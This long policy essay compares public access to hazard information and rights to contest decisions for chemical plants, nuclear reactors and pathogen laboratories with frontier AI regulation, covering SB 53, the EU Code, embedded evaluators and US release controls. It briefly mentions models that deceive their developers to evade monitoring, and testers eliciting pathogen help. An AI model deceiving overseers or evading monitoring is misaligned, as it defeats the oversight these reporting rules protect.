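A map of where a chlorine release would hurt the most people can help residents, but it can also help someone planning an attack. When the first risk management plans were due in 1999, the FBI objected to EPA's intention to put them on the internet, and Congress restricted access to the worst-case analyses that August. The Justice Department warned in 2000 that collecting the data in one place would help criminals choose targets. The public has since been able to read the analyses only on paper in federal reading rooms, unless a company chooses to release its own. EPA took the rest of the plans off its website after the attacks of September 2001. The agency concedes that the reading rooms are few, even in large states, and generally far from the communities at risk.

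In 2017 EPA gave everyone the right to request hazard information from any plant. It withdrew that right in 2019 because it thought it had given security too little weight. In 2024 it restored the right, but only for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the plant. It chose six miles because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic substances are no longer than that. Plants would have 45 days to answer a request. EPA also launched an online tool that mapped the plants and showed most of their plans, but not the worst-case analyses.

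The online tool lasted about a year. EPA had removed it by 28 April 2025, when the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters published *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). In February 2026 EPA proposed to abolish the right to request information and restore a reduced version of the tool. Users could look up a plant's regulated substances, accident history and emergency contacts, but only by county or facility name, without a map. Someone who lives near a county line might not think to search the neighboring county. Plants would also no longer have to translate the information or disclose which safety recommendations they had rejected.

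This was still a proposal on 24 September 2026, when Earthjustice published its page, and the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists it at the proposed stage. According to *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, the proposal drew about 31,000 public comments and a final rule is expected in late 2026. Until then the 2024 rule remains law, but it gives plants until 10 May 2027 to start answering requests. So no neighbour has yet been able to insist on an answer, and nobody can know how well the six-mile right would have worked.

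Bridget Bean and Trevar Kolodny, two former officials of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, argue for secrecy in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation (2026). They think even EPA's reduced tool discloses too much. Under the 2024 rule, they argue, an attacker would have had to gather information plant by plant, whereas a central database puts it in one place, and AI makes such data easier to exploit. They also criticise a study that EPA had relied on, which found no terrorist attack on North American process plants since the 1970s. They fairly object that it counted only publicly known attacks that had taken place, which excluded foiled plots. But they are wrong that one query would return the worst-case analyses of thousands of plants, because EPA would keep those in the reading rooms.

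On the other side, *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026) points out that EPA itself knows of no new data connecting disclosure with crime. Chernila and Pacenza wrote it for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of researchers that campaigns for public access to data. EPA puts the cost of the 2024 information duties at $12.8 million a year, which they calculate is about $1,112 per facility. That average is a poor guide to the cost for the smallest firms, and Bean and Kolodny note that some have five employees or fewer. Chernila and Pacenza also use the Justice Department's warning to support their own case. The department had found more than 1,000 people living within range in almost half of the worst cases for toxic chemicals. They argue that if an attack on such a plant would be a catastrophe, EPA should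 not be loosening the safety rules for the same plants.

When a refinery exploded in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026, its risk management plan was no longer online. EPA had taken down its public tool, but the facilities' locations are still available. A coalition now runs its own map showing the facilities and their distance from schools and hospitals, according to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. Attackers can use this map too, which weakens the security case for removing EPA's. The case for keeping the worst-case analyses off the internet is stronger because they have mostly stayed out of circulation.

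### What frontier developers publish and report

The new AI laws also divide information between the public and officials.

| | Open to everyone | For officials only | Deadline for a first incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical plants | Inventories and toxic releases; worst cases in reading rooms | Some security details and trade secrets | Immediately |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Risks from models in internal use; incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
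| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Incident reports | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to deal with systemic risk | Full framework and model reports; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

In California, a large frontier developer must review its framework every year and publish any significant change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. The company can redact anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The company faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a materially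 false statement about catastrophic risk.

Officials also receive a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models the company uses internally, but the public doesn't see it. A developer may use a model for months before outsiders know it exists, so the summary could be the earliest warning anyone outside the company gets.

SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. But they have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, which leaves a large gap. A chemical plant has to report a large release even if it harms no one. The EU Code is closer to the chemical rule, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, including stolen weights. Its other deadlines are two days for serious disruption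 of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

California's AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also takes reports of chemical spills. The AI reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will produce a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the names. By contrast, the operator of an American chemical plant must hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident.

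### What a distant reader can do

EPA's six-mile limit was a way to sort readers by need. Someone who lives across the road from a plant has an obvious reason to ask about it, while someone 500 miles away may just be curious or may intend harm. Developers of frontier models can't sort readers this way, because everybody may have a good reason to ask, including people it would be reckless to inform. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help somebody else repeat it. Developers therefore have a reason to redact, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction is necessary or just convenient for the developer.

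A hospital manager in Manila can read an American developer's framework as easily as a resident of San Francisco can. If it warns that new models are good at finding flaws in software, the manager can update the hospital's computers sooner and keep backups offline. This is about as practical as knowing when to close the windows during an industrial accident. But the information has to arrive before the attack, and California's law does not require the developer to warn possible victims when something goes wrong, so the manager depends on officials in Sacramento to pass the news on, perhaps through several governments.

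A family near a chlorine tank can also move away, or pay less for a house because the tank is nearby. The closest thing the manager can do is switch to another company's model, but like regional blocking, this protects the hospital only from the first model's bad advice.

People also have little incentive to read about a global risk. An 11% fall in the price of a $300,000 house is $33,000, which is enough to make most owners look into a nearby plant. In the earlier example of a global catastrophe, each person had a 0.1 in a million chance of death per year. American agencies value preventing one death at very roughly $10 million, so removing that risk would be worth about $1 a year to each person, and few people would read a long technical document for that amount. Removing it for eight billion people would be worth about $8 billion a year, although applying an American figure to the whole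 world is crude.

Investors and journalists are more promising readers, because neither has to live near the hazard. But they need comparable figures for named companies, which the AI documents mostly lack. In the inventory, every plant reports its releases of a given chemical on the same form, in pounds. Each frontier developer chooses many of its own tests and thresholds, so a reader can't rank two companies by the danger of their models. California's yearly summary will leave out developers' names, so a newspaper could not use it to report which developer had the most incidents.

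The public also has little power to enforce the duties. The 1986 Act lets private citizens sue a plant that fails to file its reports, but in 1998 the Supreme Court stopped one group from suing over late reports that the company had since filed. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties. Members of the public can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but only if they learn of it.

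### Evaluators inside the companies

If individuals have little reason to read the evidence and can't see the most important parts, someone else has to read it for them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced the arrangement, compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

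OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which both develop ways to examine how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

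These evaluators could do for safety frameworks what the air monitors did for the Toxics Release Inventory. They have the expertise to notice when a company's summary is more reassuring than its test results, and they may be able to see material redacted from the published version. They can also examine models before release, when the company can still make changes.

Their independence is limited because the companies chose them and agreed to their access, and no law obliges either company to renew it. The agreed scope can leave out the part of the business where the problem is. A delay in publication may be harmless for a study of last year's model, but not for a warning about one that goes on sale next week. METR's presence at both companies lets its staff compare them, which few outsiders can do, but if its methods miss a danger at one, they may well miss it at the other. The arrangements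 are only weeks old, so there is little to judge them on yet.

Comparing AI evaluators to bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. Bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, though their findings are normally confidential. Even those powers don't guarantee a good result. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, and most of its depositors didn't know about them. METR's staff can publish their findings, but they don't have such powers. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagreed, they could object publicly but would have no legal power to delay the release.

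## Public hearings and the right to contest a decision

People who live near a proposed American nuclear reactor can legally require the government to hear their objections and answer them in writing before it licenses the plant. Evaluators inside AI companies have no such power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives a right to a hearing to anyone "whose interest may be affected", which in practice has mostly meant people who live nearby. A person or group admitted to a licensing case to contest it is called an intervenor.

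### Contesting a reactor licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued new hearing rules in October 2026, but the older procedure still governs cases that opened before the new rules took effect. Under that procedure, the NRC publishes a notice of the application, and anyone who wants to contest it normally has 60 days to file a petition.

The petitioner must first show standing, the legal interest a person needs before a court or agency will hear their case. For a new reactor, the NRC has long presumed that anyone who lives or often spends time within 50 miles has standing, without having to calculate their own risk. Someone further away has to explain how the reactor could harm them in particular.

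The petition must also contain at least one admissible objection, or "contention", which is the hardest requirement to meet. The objection has to raise a specific issue, explain its basis, fall within the scope of the case and matter to a finding the NRC must make. It also needs supporting facts or expert opinion, and must identify what is wrong with the application or missing from it. An objection that simply says the plant is unsafe would fail because it is too general. A petitioner would have a better chance arguing that the application assumes the river water used for cooling never exceeds 30°C, when the river has reached 32°C in three of the last ten summers. Petitioners generally can't use a licensing case to argue that the NRC's own safety rules are too weak.

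A board of three judges, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, decides which objections to admit. The parties must then hand over relevant documents without being asked. Intervenors' lawyers and experts can often read trade secrets if they promise to keep them confidential. In most cases, witnesses testify in writing and the judges question them at a public hearing. Intervenors can suggest questions but need permission to cross-examine. The company must prove that its application meets the requirements.

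The board explains its decision in writing, and can reject the objection, add conditions to the licence or refuse the licence. The losing side can appeal to the NRC's commissioners and then to a federal court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *NRC v. Texas* that neither Texas nor a local landowning company could challenge the licence for a nuclear waste store, because neither was a party to the NRC's proceeding. Texas had sent the NRC comments opposing the store but had not tried to intervene, while the company had tried and failed.

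### Comanche Peak and Seabrook

Intervenors changed the design of the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. A small Dallas group, Citizens Association for Sound Energy, presented evidence from two engineers who had worked there and thought that many of the pipe supports were badly designed. In December 1983 the board ruled that the company had not shown it could find and correct design faults. The company then reinspected the plant and modified thousands of supports. In 1988 the group dropped its case in return for a seat on a safety committee and about $10 million, which covered its expenses and whistleblowers' claims. The first reactor started up in 1990, years late and billions of dollars over budget, but much of the extra money went on repairing real faults.

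Opponents of the Seabrook reactor, on the New Hampshire coast, mainly delayed it. The owners finished building it in 1986, but its ten-mile emergency planning zone extended into Massachusetts. Governor Michael Dukakis refused to take part in evacuation planning because he thought no plan could protect people on the crowded summer beaches. The NRC changed its rules so that the owners could write the plan themselves. After hearings that tested the evacuation plans, it allowed them to run the reactor as built, at full power, in March 1990. By then the main owner had gone bankrupt, although the project had been far over budget well before the evacuation dispute.

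These extreme cases come from a period when the industry was building many reactors badly, so they are weak evidence of what an average hearing achieves. They do show why money matters. Congress has barred the NRC from paying intervenors' expenses, so a group without rich supporters depends on volunteers and experts willing to work cheaply.

### The reforms under Executive Order 14300

The law firm Orrick argues for reform in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). It describes the procedure for contested hearings as formalistic, lengthy and costly, even after a major overhaul in 2004, and thinks some cases took too long over issues that had little effect on safety or the environment.

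Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months to finish it, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order also required the agency to decide on licences within 12 to 18 months. The NRC acknowledged that contested cases had often taken much longer. On 26 November 2025, the agency made its first cuts to the hearing rules. It repealed a small number of procedural rules that it considered duplicative or inconsistent with the law, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025).

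The main change to contested hearings came on 30 October 2026. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), which reprints the NRC's announcement, describes three tracks based on an application's complexity. The NRC aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Hearings will begin soon after the board admits an objection, instead of waiting for the NRC's staff to complete their technical review. The rule was due to take effect 30 days after publication, which the NRC expected in the first week of November, so it should apply from early December, and only to hearing opportunities that open from then on. There are no results to judge yet.

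An early hearing lets a company change its design before it pours concrete, when changes cost less. But intervenors will have to build their case before they can read the staff's review. A fixed timetable also leaves less time for evidence to emerge, such as that of the Comanche Peak engineers, who spoke up years after the company had applied.

The NRC has also changed its mandatory hearings, which it holds for certain licences even if nobody objects. Its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), which took effect on 15 May, removed regulations that called for specific environmental findings, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). In June the NRC (2026) moved these hearings to the start of the licensing process and refocused them on public engagement and exchanging information. More people may find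 such a hearing useful, but they can't question the finished staff review because it doesn't exist yet.

### Britain and the Aarhus Convention

In Britain, anyone can register to take part in the planning case for a new nuclear power station, wherever they live. Planning inspectors examine the project for up to six months, mostly in writing, and a minister then decides whether to approve it and publishes the reasons. The Office for Nuclear Regulation decides separately, without a contested public hearing, whether the operator can run the plant safely. An objector 200 miles away can therefore join the British case more easily than the American one, but has less chance to contest the safety of equipment such as the cooling pumps.

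The minister can also overrule the inspectors. In 2022 the inspectors for Sizewell C, a plant on the Suffolk coast, found the case for approval insufficient unless the developer could settle where its water would come from. The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, approved it anyway that July. A local group sued and lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal in 2023.

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in certain decisions and challenge them in court. Its parties include Britain, the EU and most other European countries, but not the United States. In decisions on nuclear plants, large chemical works and other listed activities, authorities must take "due account" of what the public tells them. Environmental groups that meet the requirements of national law automatically have a sufficient interest to sue, so they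 don't need to find a member who lives beside the site. Going to court must not be "prohibitively expensive". In England, a losing claimant normally pays no more than £5,000 of the other side's costs, or £10,000 if the claimant is an organisation.

The Convention also forbids discrimination based on where people live. But it concerns the environment, and its list of activities does not include training or releasing an AI model. The list does include power stations with a heat input of at least 50 megawatts, so a European might have the right to a say about the exhaust fumes from a data centre's gas plant.

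### Why courts ask where people live

The United States Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". Judges take this to mean that plaintiffs need a personal stake, and that elected politicians should deal with grievances everyone shares. People who live next to a hazard can easily prove a personal stake.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group challenged a federal rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from consultation about endangered species. Two members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened wildlife, and said they hoped to return. The Supreme Court found their plans too vague. It required plaintiffs to show an actual or imminent injury that was caused by the conduct at issue and that a court ruling would probably remedy.

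The Court used a proposed dam to explain an exception. Someone living beside the site could sue over the lack of an environmental study, even if the study might not stop the dam and construction would take years. People at the other end of the country could not. Because the neighbour lives so close, they don't need to prove that the harm will happen soon.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state argued that rising seas were taking land it owned. The Court accepted, by five votes to four, that Massachusetts had suffered a loss of its own, although climate change affects the whole world and not only people near the source of the emissions. The state could sue even if regulation would reduce the risk only somewhat. The Court also gave Massachusetts special consideration as a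 state. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the predicted losses were speculative and that American cars' contribution to them was too small to trace.

### Standing and a frontier model

Suppose a federal agency approved a frontier model, and a nurse in Ohio sued because she feared it would help someone create a pathogen. Under *Lujan*, she would be like the people who live across the country from the dam. She couldn't say when the harm would happen, and it would depend on a criminal nobody had identified. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to government surveillance partly because the feared harm depended on a similar chain of guesses.

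She might do better by joining a large organisation. In a 2006 case about a chemical that damages the ozone layer, a federal appeals court accepted that a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of non-fatal skin cancer was enough to let the Natural Resources Defense Council sue. The group had nearly half a million members, so the court could infer that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the government's rule.

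The global catastrophe in the earlier worked example gives each person a risk of 0.1 in a million per year, which is also 1 in 200,000 over fifty years. But the court's reasoning doesn't apply, because the losses are correlated. Skin cancers occur independently, so at least one member will probably get ill. The catastrophe would kill either about 5,000 members together or none. Over fifty years, the chance that it kills none is 1,999 in 2,000, so a judge would not find a probable victim among the members.

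A state could have a stronger claim under *Massachusetts v. EPA*. If criminals used a model to attack its public hospitals, the state would have its own repair bills, and it wouldn't matter that other states had them too. The state would still have to connect the attack to the decision it was challenging and show that a ruling would reduce the risk of another attack, though by then the model might already be in use everywhere.

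Congress could avoid some of these problems by allowing agencies to admit anyone to their hearings, since the constitutional limits bind federal courts, not agencies. Many American states have an official consumer advocate who intervenes in electricity-price cases for customers who each have too little at stake to hire a lawyer. An advocate for the public could do the same in a case about an AI model.

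### Decisions nobody can contest

Even an advocate with standing would need a government decision to contest. The NRC's hearing ends with an official granting or refusing a licence, but a company usually decides for itself when to release an AI model, even under California's SB 53.

In June 2026 a US executive order created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

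Within days, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban non-Americans from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

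This was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to an analysis in Lawfare. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the regulations a strained fit, and Just Security notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. A hearing might have answered both points. But the government issued its decisions in letters to one company, without public notice, and the export-control statute exempts most such decisions from the usual court review.

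Even in an ordinary court case, people who lost access to the model would have had a stronger claim than people who might be endangered by its release. A foreign security researcher could name the day the model stopped working and the contract they lost as a result. Someone who thought the department had lifted the ban too soon would have been in the same position as the nurse in Ohio.

In July, officials began dictating which organisations could use new frontier models, according to a CNBC article that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. If so, the government is licensing models without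 issuing a document that outsiders could read or appeal.

The rules are also hidden. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reported that the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued in September to enforce a request for information about the framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Even the worst-case analyses of American chemical plants are more accessible than the framework.

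### The MONITOR Act's approval step

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the approval requirement as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a different proposal, in which a federal evaluator must test each model but can't block it, and the developer can release it if the evaluator misses a deadline. Under that proposal, opponents of a release would have little to appeal, because no official would have approved it.

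The MONITOR Act's approval would be a public decision, and courts can normally review an agency's final decisions, but that doesn't guarantee a hearing beforehand. Reactor neighbours have one because Congress wrote it into the Atomic Energy Act. An AI law would need a similar provision and a rule on who can use it. Otherwise the approval step would mainly help developers, who clearly have standing when an agency refuses them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights count as speech. In older film censorship cases, such protections included a quick decision and access to a court soon after. They would strengthen the applicant's position and leave less time for a public hearing.

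A six-month hearing, the NRC's target for its simplest cases, could last longer than a model stays at the frontier. It would be more practical to hold a full hearing on the safety standards that all models must meet, and a short hearing on whether a particular model meets them. Intervenors would also need to see the verification organisations' results, with protective orders for the dangerous parts.

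### Other ways to be heard

The table compares a reactor hearing with five substitutes.

| | Who may take part | What evidence they see | Who must answer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC contested hearing | People with standing and an admissible objection | The application, relevant documents and some secrets | The board, in a written ruling |
| Public comment on US federal rules | Anyone | The proposal and its published support | The agency, if the comment is significant |
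| Drafting of the EU Code | Participants admitted by the EU's AI Office | Drafts, but not companies' private test results | Nobody individually |
| Citizens' assembly | A small group chosen by lottery | Briefings and expert witnesses | Nobody, unless a government promises to |
| Whistleblower protection in California | Certain employees | What they see at work | The largest developers, through monthly updates |
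| Suit by a state attorney general | The attorney general | Documents the company must hand over | The company and the court |

**Public comment** is the most open of these. A hospital manager in Manila can comment on an American rule without showing standing, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignores a serious objection. But only someone with standing can bring that case, and people may have to comment on a general rule long before anyone knows what a particular model can do. The 2026 framework didn't go through public comment.

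Members of Congress have also consulted on draft bills, but they don't have to respond to the comments they receive. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. In a statement published by Obernolte's office, their colleague Scott Peters credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the later bill, the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues note that Trahan's December revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. The comments may have contributed to that change, but the November elections may have too.

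Drafting of the EU Code began with nearly 1,000 participants and went through three published drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The independent experts who led it could explain their choices but didn't have to reply to each participant. They also held separate workshops for the companies that build the models. Campaigners criticised these workshops as privileged access.

**Citizens' assemblies** are one of the few ways to include people regardless of where a hazard is. In 2021 organisers used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world for a Global Assembly on climate change. Its members presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but no government had to respond. An assembly could say how much risk people will accept from AI, but its members would depend on experts chosen by the organisers and would rarely see a company's confidential tests.

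**Whistleblowers** may know about a danger before anyone outside the company. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send the person who used it a monthly update on the investigation. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem may have less protection. A draft federal law would also ban retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Whistleblowers' accounts can also influence politics. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited them in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards. The groups also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do.

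State attorneys general are the closest equivalent to the intervenor, since they can demand documents and force a company to answer in court. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have sent them redacted audit reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But they choose their own cases, and a resident generally can't make them bring one. They also answer to their own state's voters, not to people abroad such as the hospital manager in Manila.

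## When neighbours decide about a worldwide hazard: pathogen laboratories

A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses has a fixed site and neighbours, as a reactor does, but an infection that starts there can spread wherever infected people travel. In the spring of 2004, a graduate student caught SARS, a severe lung disease, while working at a virology institute in Beijing. She took a train home to Anhui province, hundreds of kilometres away, and her mother, who nursed her there, died of the disease. The outbreak infected nine people before health officials stopped it.

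The worst accident at a pathogen laboratory would cause a pandemic. Yet in the United States, the people living beside these laboratories have fought hardest over them in court.

### Biosafety levels

American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, each with stricter requirements for equipment and procedures than the one below. Level 1 (BSL-1) is for the safest microbes. According to the NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment Reader's Guide* (2012), BSL-2 is for moderately hazardous agents and BSL-3 is for those that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. BSL-4 is for exotic, life-threatening agents that carry a high risk of airborne infection inside the laboratory. Staff in BSL-4 laboratories wear sealed suits supplied with air.

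A higher biosafety level doesn't mean a greater pandemic risk. Ebola belongs in BSL-4 because it is often fatal and was untreatable for a long time, but it spreads mainly through direct contact. The viruses that cause SARS and the 1918 influenza spread through the air, and scientists may handle both at BSL-3.

### Boston University's laboratory

After someone posted letters containing anthrax in 2001, an expert panel told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, that the country had too little BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory space. In September 2003 the NIH gave Boston University $128 million towards a laboratory on its medical campus, in a crowded part of the city where many residents are poor.

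Massachusetts required an environmental report before state agencies could issue permits. The developer, a partnership tied to the university, submitted a draft that covered parking, shadows and solar glare but not the research. State officials then asked for a worst-case scenario. The developer assumed that a container of anthrax was dropped and every containment system failed, and calculated that the most exposed person outside would inhale 0.0024 of a spore. But anthrax doesn't pass from person to person, so this scenario could not have caused an epidemic. The final report also didn't examine less crowded sites, although a Roxbury community group had asked for that.

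The state accepted the report on 15 November 2004. Three days earlier, its own laboratory had confirmed a case of tularaemia, a bacterial disease that had made three of the university's researchers ill in a BSL-2 laboratory. The developer told the state's environment secretary about the illnesses in February 2005.

Ten residents sued, and in December 2007 the state's highest court ruled for them. The developer had argued that the law covered only likely harm and that a release was very unlikely. In *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority*, Justice Spina (2007) answered that the test was whether a release would probably cause damage if it happened, however unlikely the release was. His reading resembles the consequence-based method of setting safety distances, which also ignores accident frequency.

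Justice Robert Cordy agreed with the result but wanted to limit it. He wrote that hospitals, prisons and food factories can also release pathogens, and that the law did not require a worst-case study for each of them. In his view, the state erred by asking for a proper worst case and a comparison of sites and then approving a report without them.

At the hearing that September, the chief justice had described the residents' campaign as a not-in-my-backyard squabble, according to *Judge's remarks irk BU biolab opponents* (Smith, 2007). The residents did want the laboratory somewhere else, but the gap they found in the report mattered to people far outside Boston.

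### The federal case and the new assessment

Residents and the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, had also sued the NIH in federal court in May 2006. The NIH agreed to study the risks again. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed a draft of the new study in November 2007 and called it "not sound and credible". Among other faults, the draft assumed that staff would drive to work, although many people in central Boston take the bus or subway, where an airborne virus could spread to other passengers.

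The NIH appointed a second panel of 16 experts and spent four more years on the work. In September 2010 the Research Council's committee still could not endorse the analyses it saw, but by December 2011 it was largely satisfied.

The finished assessment ran to 2,717 pages and covered 13 pathogens and about 300 possible accidents. It compared Boston with a suburban site in Tyngsborough, Massachusetts, and a rural one in Peterborough, New Hampshire. One important way a pathogen could reach the public was through a worker who didn't notice or report an exposure and went home infected. The 1918 influenza virus was the most likely to reach the public this way, about once in 550 to 16,000 years.

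Moving the laboratory would have made little difference to that risk. The analysts assumed that people have 15% fewer contacts in the suburb and 50% fewer in the country, but so many people commute to and from both places that infections would soon spread elsewhere. Saris (2013) reports in *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al* that the assessment did not find that people close to the Boston site were at greater risk than those in the wider area. A severe earthquake was an exception, because it could release pathogens directly onto the nearest streets.

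The long intervals in the assessment depend heavily on modelling. Its best evidence on BSL-4 safety was a record of 700,000 working hours without an infection, which a laboratory with 50 full-time staff would reach in about seven years. By the usual statistical rule, seven years without an infection cannot exclude a true rate of one every two or three years. Most infections would be noticed before they spread, but the record is too short to confirm intervals of centuries.

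Nobody could estimate how often sabotage or theft would occur. A confidential study ranked insiders as the greatest threat. The judge, Patti Saris, read it under seal, but the residents couldn't see or challenge it.

Saris ruled for the NIH in September 2013. Federal environmental law requires an agency to look hard at the consequences of a decision, but the agency may still choose a site that critics think unwise.

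By then the building had stood mostly empty since 2008, according to The Boston Globe's *BU Lab will Begin Studying Deadly Viruses* (2017). BSL-2 work had started in 2012, and BSL-3 work followed in January 2014. The city's health commission approved BSL-4 work on 6 December 2017 (BU Today, *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light*, 2017), nine years after construction ended. The lawsuits caused only some of this delay. The Conservation Law Foundation (2011) blamed the university for failing to write an adequate report in its first two attempts.

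Because the dispute centred on BSL-4 and Ebola, the laboratory could work at BSL-3, the level used for SARS and pandemic influenza, almost four years before it could work at BSL-4. In October 2022 its scientists reported a BSL-3 experiment in which they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original Covid-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, fewer than the original strain but far more than Omicron, which killed none. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. NIH officials said they should have heard about it beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to tell them.

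### The animal disease laboratory in Kansas

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but it spreads so fast among cattle and pigs that other countries stop buying meat from wherever it appears. The United States has been free of it since 1929. For decades the government kept research on the live virus off the mainland, on Plum Island, near Long Island. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) describes the plan to replace Plum Island with a laboratory in Kansas as a shift in national policy.

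States competed to host the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility. The Department of Homeland Security considered six sites and formally chose Manhattan, Kansas, in January 2009. A Texas consortium that lost sued, arguing that the department had underrated the danger from tornadoes. In Butner, North Carolina, another finalist, local politicians had withdrawn their support after residents objected. Kansas eventually contributed about $300 million to the project.

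Most of the pressure for a better risk assessment came from Congress and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for it. After the office questioned the department's analysis, Congress ordered a new one and asked the Research Council to review it. Congress also withheld construction money until the review was complete, according to The Hagstrom Report's *Risk study on Kansas animal disease research facility still not definitive*.

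The review came out in November 2010. Using the department's own figures, the committee calculated a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years, as ScienceBlog's *DHS report on risks of proposed Kansas biocontainment lab is incomplete* reported. An outbreak would cost $9 billion to $50 billion. The true risk could have been higher, because the department had left out the daily cleaning of large animal rooms. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) also criticised the department for ignoring how close the site was to veterinary clinics and a football stadium.

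In 2012 the department published a revised estimate of about 0.11%. With the same range of damage, the change looks like this:

| | Chance of an escape in 50 years | Average interval between escapes | Expected loss over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 figures | 70% | About 42 years | $6.3 billion to $35 billion |
| 2012 figures | 0.11% | About 45,000 years | $10 million to $55 million |

The building would cost $1.14 billion, according to KCUR (2012). The expected loss was several times that amount on the earlier figures, but at most a few per cent of it on the later ones.

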